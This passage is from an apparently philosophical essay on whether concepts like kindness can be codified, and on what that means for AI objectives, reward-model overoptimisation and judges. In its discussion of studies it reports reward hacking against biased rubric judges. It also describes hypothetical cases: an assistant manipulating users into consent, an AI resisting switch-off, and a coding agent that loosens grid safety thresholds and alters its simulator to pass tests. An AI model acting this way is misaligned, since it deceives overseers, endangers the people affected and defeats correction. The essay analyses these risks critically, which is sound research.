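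Delphi was right 86.9 per cent of the time when trained on 0.1 per cent of the examples and 93.2 per cent when trained on all of them, so a thousand times as many examples roughly halved the error. Accuracy was still improving, and with more examples the error might have kept shrinking or levelled off. Some of the remaining error may also come from disagreement among crowdworkers, which no amount of data about the situations would remove.

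The public then sent Delphi more than four million queries. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts. Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. The visitors were looking for mistakes, but the test set was not designed to expose them. It came from the same collection as the training examples, which included few questions about such extreme amounts.

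Jiang and colleagues collected queries that Delphi had got wrong, asked crowdworkers to judge them, and trained an improved model on the answers. This is like finding a counterfeit and adding a clause to exclude it, except that they added examples instead of clauses. The new model made fewer errors but still made some. On a test of whether the model affirmed the same human rights for everyone, failures fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent.

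### Moral judgement in newer models

Later models can do much of this without training on anybody's moral verdicts. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested four *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as chatbots. They gave each model 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", without the human labels. Their method labels a few claims true or false at random, then searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another. The resulting labels matched the human ones at least 81 per cent of the time for every model. When asked directly, the smallest Llama model did little better than chance.

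Alizadeh and colleagues also used ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios. A Mistral model's accuracy rose from 67 to 96 per cent on everyday questions about whether an act was clearly wrong. The same model reached only 60 per cent on the part labelled "utilitarian", where the task is to choose the more pleasant of two experiences. "Pleasant" is at least as plausibly a descriptive term as "painful", so the model did much better on the more evaluative question. The comparison is rough, because choosing between two pleasant experiences may be harder than recognising an obvious wrong.

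ETHICS also contains mostly obvious cases, because it includes only scenarios on which enough raters agreed, for example four out of five. Models might score much lower on a test of tact or kindness that kept the ambiguous cases.

Most of these questions use thin concepts such as "wrong". The virtue part of ETHICS comes closest to testing thick concepts, because it asks models to identify character traits, but Alizadeh and colleagues report results only for the other four parts. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) objects that identifying traits doesn't measure whether a model follows virtue ethics, since any plausible moral theory includes some account of character. That is a fair criticism of the benchmark's labels, but it matters less here because the question is whether a model can recognise cruelty, whichever theory it follows.

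### Optimising against a learned judge

Delphi's visitors looked for mistakes by hand. When developers optimise a language model's answers against a learned judge, the search is automatic and much longer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the results in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to make all the comparisons would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights, which chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these choices. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked how the gold model scored those answers.

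The gold score rose at first and then fell. When the proxy picked the best of *n* answers, the gain in gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy and *d* is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the selected answers depart from what the model would ordinarily write. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain peaks at 1 when the proxy picks from about 150 answers, and is down to 0.66 when it picks from 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, followed a different formula but produced a similar rise and fall.

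Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise would not explain the fall. Either the errors had some other distribution or a different form of Goodhart's law was involved.

The gold model was a network, so a complete finite rule for the true score existed. Optimisation still found answers that the proxies scored too highly. A learned judge can therefore fail under optimisation even if its target is codifiable, which extends the lesson of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem to trained systems. But the experiment can't show how a judge trained on real human verdicts about kindness would fail.

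Larger proxies did better. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, but above that their gold scores improved with more data. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on ordinary held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size. Accuracy on ordinary cases may therefore help predict accuracy on optimised ones, at least when the proxies are similar in kind and trained on similar data.

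*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows more clearly how much data helps. Its gold model has 70 billion weights, its proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion, and the number of comparisons, M, runs from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the researchers found the amount of optimisation that gave the highest gold score. This peak grew very slowly, roughly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted much worse.

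Aouad and colleagues derive the same growth from a simple model in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true score. If there is no limit on how far the system may depart from its original answers, its average gain can be at most

σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only about 37 per cent. More data also makes a longer search worthwhile, but the best divergence limit grows only with the logarithm of M.

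In that model, as in Marklund and colleagues', answers have no pattern from which to learn about new ones. The proxies in the experiments must have learned something general, though, because the researchers tested them on prompts that were not in the training data. The patternless model predicts slow improvement, but improvement was also slow in the experiments, where the target was the gold model, a network with a definite rule that could be written down in full. A learning curve like this one therefore can't show whether real answers have no pattern or a complex one.

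### Stronger judges and their biases

Developers now often use a capable language model to judge answers against a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats such a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus random noise. If the judge is biased toward long or flattering answers, training can raise the score by making answers longer or more flattering while their true quality stays the same or falls. Averaging repeated scores would reduce the noise but not the bias.

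In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, larger models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, still learned to exploit the training judge. The three stronger judges on the checking panel, which must all agree before a criterion counts as met, are also an imperfect standard. They scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1 for agreement with human graders in medicine and science, which is within the range of agreement between human graders.

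*Rubric Dropout* tracks a more specific sign of gaming, the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but a stronger judge rejects. Like the panel, this measure can't detect a criterion that the rubric left out. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models learned to satisfy a rubric's literal wording while the overall quality of their answers fell. It proposes repairing defects in the rubric before training begins.

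These experiments covered general instructions, medicine and science. None involved training a judge on kindness, optimising letters against it and then asking people whether the letters were kind. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings came closer, but OpenAI made several other changes at the same time. A judge's accuracy on ordinary letters would so far be weak evidence of its accuracy on the letters an optimiser finds.

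### Whether there is a correct answer key

All these moral accuracy figures also depend on somebody knowing the right answers. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no benchmark could measure whether a system is ethical. A benchmark needs an answer key, and a key for ethics would have to contain the morally correct answers. This requires that there are moral facts and that we can discover them, which many philosophers deny.

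Asking the public doesn't solve this problem. LaCroix and Luccioni discuss the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A car that copied the most popular choices would reflect what the players preferred, but we would need a further argument to show that they were right. Dilemmas are an especially poor source of answers because philosophers design them to have no agreed solution.

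A vision system can learn to recognise unicorns even though there are none. LaCroix and Luccioni answer this possible objection by noting that the pictures of unicorns are real. Social conventions are real too, and LaCroix and Luccioni allow that there may be facts about them, but matching those conventions would show only that a model was conventional.

This objection is awkward for both sides. If nothing makes one verdict on cruelty more correct than another, cruelty has no extension for a description to capture or miss. That result conflicts with McDowell's view that people do get such things right. The objection is also weaker for a word like "polite", because conventions settle much of what is polite.

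If there are moral facts, insiders still make mistakes about them. Delphi was trained on the judgments of crowdworkers, most of them educated white Americans, and inherited some of their prejudices. To measure these prejudices, Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property" and counted any output that disagreed as an error. The answer key came from the researchers' stated moral assumption that everyone should have the same rights, not from a poll.

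LaCroix and Luccioni have another argument that doesn't depend on whether moral facts exist. Systems in the real world meet rare situations that no benchmark includes, and a mistake there can hurt people, while a chess program in an unfamiliar position can only lose a game. This is a good reason to distrust a high benchmark score, but a benchmark for recognising pedestrians would have the same gap, so the problem isn't specific to ethics.

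### Why a trained model may not be an outsider

Even if a model's verdicts on kindness are correct, a defender of McDowell can still say that the model is not an outsider. Developers train base models on websites, books and articles, often trillions of words in total (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). That text is full of people praising, blaming, apologising and arguing about who was unkind to whom. McDowell's outsider, by contrast, sees verdicts, but nobody has explained their point to her.

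The reply convincingly defends McDowell's premise about learning. It does less to defend uncodifiability, because a network's weights compute the same thing however the network acquired them. Similarly, if a very wise person wrote down a rule for kindness that always worked, someone with no interest in kindness could still apply it after she died.

Groff and Symons (2023) would reject an earlier step. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, they argue that an AI system cannot have *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, because exercising it is not a matter of following rules or generalising from cases. If they are right, a network that still classified every case correctly would do so as an outsider, without grasping the concept's point. If a network can grasp the point of kindness, finite arithmetic is enough to produce an insider's verdicts. Either result would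 count against uncodifiability, so its defenders need the network to misclassify some cases. That is plausible for present models, but the concept's complexity would explain the mistakes equally well.

Looking inside the models might show whether they have found a real similarity among kind acts or only learned a long list of them. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined 14 models using pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Other pairs differed in prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. They copied the output of individual components from one phrase to the other and measured how much the model's answer changed.

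In every model, the ten components selected for their effect on moral answers played the same role in answers about the other standards. When the prompt included the word "morally", these components accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on the other normative pairs. Without that word, their share on moral pairs was about 10 per cent lower. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, disabling the ten components removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between the model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable acts, while disabling ten random components removed 1 to 3 per cent.

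So these models seem to have general components for evaluation, which they use for cruelty, rudeness and recklessness. This fits Elstein and Hurka's suggestion that thick concepts share a thin evaluation. It doesn't show that cruel acts share a descriptive feature, because many unrelated signals could feed into the same components. The cases may instead be unified by the model's response to them, which is how Tsu, replying on McDowell's behalf, explained the unity of pious acts.

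### An outsider test for machines

Researchers could try to build a model that really is an outsider. Linguists already do something similar with grammar. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on sentences with the subject right next to the verb. These models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two. The experimenters controlled the training text, so they knew the models could not have copied the answer.

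A version for kindness might go as follows:

1. Take a large body of text and remove the evaluative words, along with any passage in which someone praises, blames, thanks or apologises.
2. Train a model from scratch on what is left.
3. Teach it an invented word, such as "dorp", by showing it a few thousand acts and labelling the kind ones as dorps.
4. Test it on new acts, including kinds of act that were missing from the examples and acts that another system has optimised to pass as dorps.

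The third step restores some verdicts. McDowell's outsider can watch the locals, and a model with no verdicts could not tell which of countless groupings to learn. The experimenters should also train an ordinary model on the unfiltered text and teach both models the invented code of etiquette. If the filtered model learned the code as well as the ordinary one but did much worse on dorps, the missing evaluative talk would be a likely reason. If it did equally well on dorps, even with the optimised cases, that would be strong evidence against McDowell's second premise.

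The first step may be impossible to do cleanly. "Steal", "victim" and "comfort" all carry some evaluation, and so does a story in which a boy mocks a crying child and his friends stop speaking to him. Removing every such story would also remove much of the psychology that a descriptive account of kindness needs, and the model might then fail just because it lacked information about people. If the stories stay in, the model might learn the point of kindness from them. Liga and colleagues found that their models relied on the evaluation components even when the prompt didn't ask for a judgement, so removing evaluative words doesn't guarantee that a model stops evaluating.

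Nobody appears to have published a full test. Alizadeh and colleagues came closest by withholding the human verdicts, but their models had learned from ordinary text, and the claims contained words such as "polite". They also note that their method seems to work only for concepts already prominent in the base model. Repeating their search on a model trained on filtered text would show whether such a model forms a grouping for kindness without training on text that discusses it.

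## What each explanation implies for giving machines objectives

Developers have to give machines objectives before anyone runs an outsider test on a model. Some writers think they needn't wait for the result, because any attempt to specify what people value must fail in principle. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, as saying that people use "impossible" both when somebody has a mathematical proof from stated assumptions and when they only mean "I can't see any way to do that." Not seeing a way may be a good reason to try another method, but it doesn't show that a concept has no pattern.

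### Arguments that specification must fail

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) start from the anti-codifiability thesis, the claim that no list of rules captures human moral judgement. They argue that moral judgement requires abilities no robot could have, such as perceiving a fact as a moral consideration. They conclude that robots can't replicate it, and that this counts against using autonomous weapons.

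Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's argument takes uncodifiability as a premise but doesn't need shapelessness. The premise is plausible if it means that nobody could write down rules for a person to follow. But a trained network doesn't follow rules of that kind, so a robot that uses one might still reach the right verdicts. If the premise means that no finite rule of any kind would work, it rules out the network too, but then it needs a defence that McDowell's argument doesn't supply. They also argue that a robot with perfect verdicts would not act for the right reasons. That objection concerns motive, and it would stand even if every moral concept had a simple pattern.

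Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue more broadly, following Wittgenstein, that no rule of any kind can contain the criteria for its own application. Anyone who follows a rule has to interpret it, and a rule about how to interpret it would need interpretation too. So a clever machine may find a reading of its instructions that is valid but that nobody wanted.

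Badea and Artus give an example from American football. Players once linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. This "flying wedge" was legal and very effective, but it was dangerous and made the game dull, so the sport banned it. Badea and Artus think the ban protected values such as skill and flair, which the rules never mention and which people may not have known they cared about until the wedge threatened them.

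But the players didn't misread any rule, since everyone agreed that a touchdown scored behind a wedge was a touchdown. The example shows that people can satisfy one rule in many unwelcome ways, which is different from the rule having many meanings. The sport dealt with the omission by adding another rule. The argument about interpretation is also too general to explain counterfeits, for the same reason that McDowell's quietism is. It doesn't depend on shapelessness or uncodifiability.

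Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, offers something closer to a proof. Let O be the true classification of states as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in a system's specification. The entropy H(O) measures in bits how uncertain O is to begin with. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem says that whenever the truth about harm is external to the specification,

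I(O; I) < H(O),

so some uncertainty always remains.

In the proof sketch, Young reasons that O is external and so contains information the specification lacks, whereas a perfect specification would determine O completely. This assumes what it sets out to prove. If somebody tosses a coin ten times and writes down the results, the tosses are external to the written record, but the record removes all ten bits of uncertainty about them.

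Young also proposes measuring how much of the entropy in people's harm labels a system's predictions capture. If the labels for 1,000 cases of medical triage had an entropy of 0.8 bits and the predictions captured 0.4 bits of that, the gap would be 0.4 bits. This would show that this system fell short of the labels, but not that every possible system must.

Young compares these limits to the halting problem. No single procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, even though "eventually stops" is a short and exact description. If harm were like halting, designers could state exactly what they wanted to avoid but would sometimes be unable to tell whether they had avoided it. They could reduce this measurement problem by building only systems simple enough to check. Young's argument therefore depends only on incompleteness, which Young assumes.

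Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, combines three older problems:

- David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought": records of what people chose don't entail anything about what they ought to choose.
- Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism: values such as liberty and mercy can conflict, with no common scale on which to rank them.
- An extension of the "frame problem" in AI: a capable system changes the world, so the value concepts that its designers encoded stop fitting it.

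Spizzirri concludes that optimising any formal representation of values, even one learned from data, cannot by itself keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable.

Hume's gap and Berlin's pluralism are both compatible with a complete description of kindness. A description could fit all and only kind acts without entailing that anyone ought to be kind, just as "H2O" fits all water without entailing that anyone ought to drink it. Pluralism rules out a single score, but a finite rule is still possible. Suppose attention and care have no common scale, so one friendship is better than another only if it has more of one and no less of the other. That rule is complete even though it leaves many pairs of friendships unranked. Spizzirri replies that a system still has to act, so it must either weigh the unranked options in some hidden way or pick arbitrarily. But if both options are real friendships,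 the system will produce a real friendship even if it picks arbitrarily.

The frame problem is more relevant to counterfeits. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that must get its users' consent before it does anything important. It builds an emotional rapport with them, and they begin to approve actions they would once have refused. Spizzirri calls this an ethical category that did not exist when the designers wrote the rule. But English courts were setting aside gifts made under undue influence in the nineteenth century, so the designers could have included a clause about such influence. Another of Spizzirri's examples is a case of faulty measurement, because human raters can't tell that a system's clear explanations don't reflect how it reached its answers.

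Designers could revise the specification whenever such a case appears. Spizzirri answers that this only turns "a static trap into a moving trap", because the system's next effect on the world makes the revision obsolete. But a slightly outdated specification could still be usable if designers revise it faster than value concepts change, and Spizzirri doesn't estimate the speed of either. The argument depends on specifications repeatedly becoming incomplete. Spizzirri gives some reason to expect this, but doesn't show that designers must fall behind.

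### Changing the proxy

If the designers have forgotten a condition, they can add it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the harder case in which no proxy can include everything, and ask whether repeatedly changing which features the proxy includes would help.

Their method relies on the *sensitivity* of each feature, which is how much true utility rises for each unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

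where U is utility, C is cost and sᵢ is the amount of the feature.

In the example where a relationship is worth attention plus care, suppose two people start with 2 units of attention and 4 of care, which uses all 20 units of resources and makes the relationship worth 6. Attention is then four times as sensitive as care, so the company should reward attention. As the system moves resources into attention, the value rises to about 6.64, where the two sensitivities are equal and the company should stop. If it waits until care has fallen to 1, the relationship is worth only 5.17 and care is nine times as sensitive as attention, so the company should switch to rewarding care.

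Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that rewarding the most sensitive features improves outcomes, at least near the starting point, if the system is *efficient*, meaning that it gives up an omitted feature only to raise a rewarded one. Without this condition, a system might destroy a great deal of care for a tiny gain in attention, and in the worst case people would do best to switch it off immediately. The system must also change things slowly enough for people to replace the proxy in time.

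These conditions guarantee some gain, but not the best outcome. To reach it, the designer rewards the most sensitive and the least sensitive features together and makes the system hold everything else constant. Resources then move from where they matter least to where they matter most. The designer repeats this process until the sensitivities are equal.

Neth objects that the designer would need to measure each feature in turn, but people use proxies because they can't measure everything. In the example, the company would have to start rewarding care, but it had rewarded attention only because it couldn't measure care. The designer would also have to know how sensitive every feature was, which means measuring true utility, and to hold constant some features that she may be unable to observe. Finally, the proof of convergence assumes Compactness, which Neth rejects as too strong.

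Neth's objections don't affect the simplest repair, which is to add something measurable that the designer merely forgot. But they are serious for friendship, even if friendships share a pattern. Shapelessness would add another difficulty, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's designer chooses from a fixed list of features that matter. If friendships fall into unrelated kinds, a new kind may depend on a feature missing from that list.

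### Stopping early

Neth's alternative, "chill optimization", requires less knowledge. The designers optimise the best proxy they have, watch whether things are getting better or worse, and stop if they get worse. With the pair who started with 3 units each of attention and care, a company that stopped as soon as their friendship began to deteriorate would leave it close to its best possible value. The company would never have to measure care, but it would have to notice the deterioration.

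According to Neth, this could go wrong if the damage appears only after a delay, if something other than the optimisation is causing the decline, or if an AI system resists being switched off.

Maier and colleagues call for a principled limit on optimising general-purpose AI, because nobody can locate in advance the point at which a proxy starts to fail. Setting a limit beforehand would avoid the need to watch for that point. But not knowing where the point is also makes the limit hard to choose, since it may come too late, or so early that most of the benefit is lost.

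Limited optimisation can help even if the good has no pattern at all, as a further result by Marklund and colleagues shows. Their designer starts with policies that use no information about the world or about anyone's preferences. The system then maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from the starting policies),

where a larger λ means stronger optimisation. They prove that however few bits of information the proxy may contain about the true reward, some proxy and some λ will do better on average than the starting policies. The only condition is that there must be some chance that those policies differ in true value. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. It guarantees that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but doesn't tell the designer how to find them.

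### Keeping a judge

Stopping early already relies on a judge, because someone who watches for deterioration has to recognise a good friendship. If no description of friendship can succeed, the company has to rely on judges much more, and people who have the concept would decide each case, as tenure committees do.

The difficulty starts when the company turns those decisions into a target. Suppose it records "kind" or "not kind" beside each letter and rewards the system for every "kind". The system then optimises for letters that receive this mark. Kind letters receive it, but so may letters that flatter the judge, leave out what she would object to, or go to whichever judge is most lenient. The recorded verdict is a proxy for kindness, even if the judge understands kindness perfectly and nobody has tried to define it. It also can't reflect anything that happens after she gives it.

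One of Badea and Artus's own remedies has this problem. They suggest giving machines "relational" values, such as being trusted by a particular person, because that person's opinion provides a measure and the machine needs no definition of honesty. But confidence tricksters also win people's trust, so being trusted is only a proxy for deserving trust, which is what the designers want.

The more options a system can try on the company's judges, the more likely it is to find one they wrongly approve, just as with a written specification. A judge who reviews a single draft before it goes out is therefore a much better safeguard than one whose verdicts serve as a training target. But this safeguard is expensive, and Spizzirri is right that asking a person about every decision doesn't scale.

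### Naming a good without defining it

Designers can also name the value they want and let the machine interpret it. Someone who says "write her a kind reply" refers to kindness without defining it, just as people asked for water before they knew any chemistry. This works if the recipient knows what counts as kind and tries to be kind.

Employers routinely give incomplete instructions. In their 2018 work on incomplete contracts, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. It knocks over a vase in its path because the reward doesn't account for the vase. A human worker's contract wouldn't cover the vase either, but she would walk around it because she knows that law and custom supply terms nobody wrote down. The two researchers propose that AI researchers study how people use law and custom to fill such gaps, and try to build systems that can do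 the same.

Their proposal makes sense under either explanation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list the usual reasons for incomplete contracts, such as mistakes and the cost of drafting, and none of these implies that the missing terms are impossible to describe. But courts can also fill a gap when nobody can describe the missing terms in general. A judge can decide whether a landlord gave reasonable notice without knowing whether all reasonable notices have something descriptive in common.

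Legal interpretation has limits too. Badea and Artus describe taxation as an arms race, in which advisers find schemes that obey the letter of the law but defeat its purpose, and regulators then add or change a rule. The advisers often understand the purpose but are paid to pursue something else. A machine could likewise understand kindness and still produce counterfeits of it, if its training had rewarded approval. Courts also usually rule after the damage is done, which is too late when the damage can't be undone, as with the broken vase.

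Anthropic gives instructions of this kind in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, and that it tries to explain the rules it does impose. The constitution still contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic does not define words such as "good" and "ethical", but says it uses them in their ordinary sense. Where the text is unclear, it asks the model to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent.

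Anthropic's main argument against relying on rules is that they often don't cover situations that arise, and following them rigidly then leads to bad results. This is an argument from incompleteness, so it doesn't depend on whether goodness has a descriptive pattern.

Training a model to follow such a document brings back the problem of recorded verdicts. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Spizzirri objects that the model learns which revisions count as compliant, but not what the principles mean. The objection goes too far, because children also learn what "kind" means partly by hearing which acts people call kind. But the training signal is still a classification, and a developer who optimises hard against it may get answers that only look principled.

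### Where the two explanations recommend different actions

Many precautions are worth taking on either explanation, because a counterfeit does less harm if people can detect and undo it. Designers can limit how hard a system optimises, keep the ability to switch it off, and continue searching for counterfeits. Badea and Artus add that a machine should have only as much causal power as its moral reasoning can handle.

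The explanations differ on how long the company needs its judges. If the designers have only left out a few conditions, they can add clauses until the search finds no more counterfeits, then rely on the description alone for similar cases. If friendship is uncodifiable and the range of cases is unlimited, no description will be complete, so someone must stay available to judge the exceptions. If friendship is shapeless but codifiable, a finite list could eventually replace the judges, but the company should bring them back whenever an unfamiliar kind of friendship appears.

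The data the company should collect also depends on whether all friendships share a pattern. If they do, more examples of a familiar kind may be enough. If they don't, the company would learn more from a few examples of an unfamiliar kind.

The choice of raters depends on whether people can find a pattern without evaluating. If there is a pattern and the designers can state it, the company can give a manual to raters who have no interest in friendship. If McDowell is right, no manual would prepare such raters for new cases. Elstein and Hurka believe in a pattern but still expect outsiders to miss it unless they make evaluations of their own, so the existence of a pattern doesn't settle who should judge.

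A company that doesn't know which explanation is right can compare the consequences of each mistake. Keeping judges it doesn't need wastes their wages, but dismissing judges it does need may let counterfeits go unnoticed in the next unfamiliar case. Some companies might take that risk with a friendship app. Marklund and colleagues imagine a more dangerous case, in which a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy counts outages and passed simulation tests, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Whether the grid has blacked out is a matter of fact, but its operator would have at least as much reason to keep people watching the agent as the friendship company has to keep its judges.
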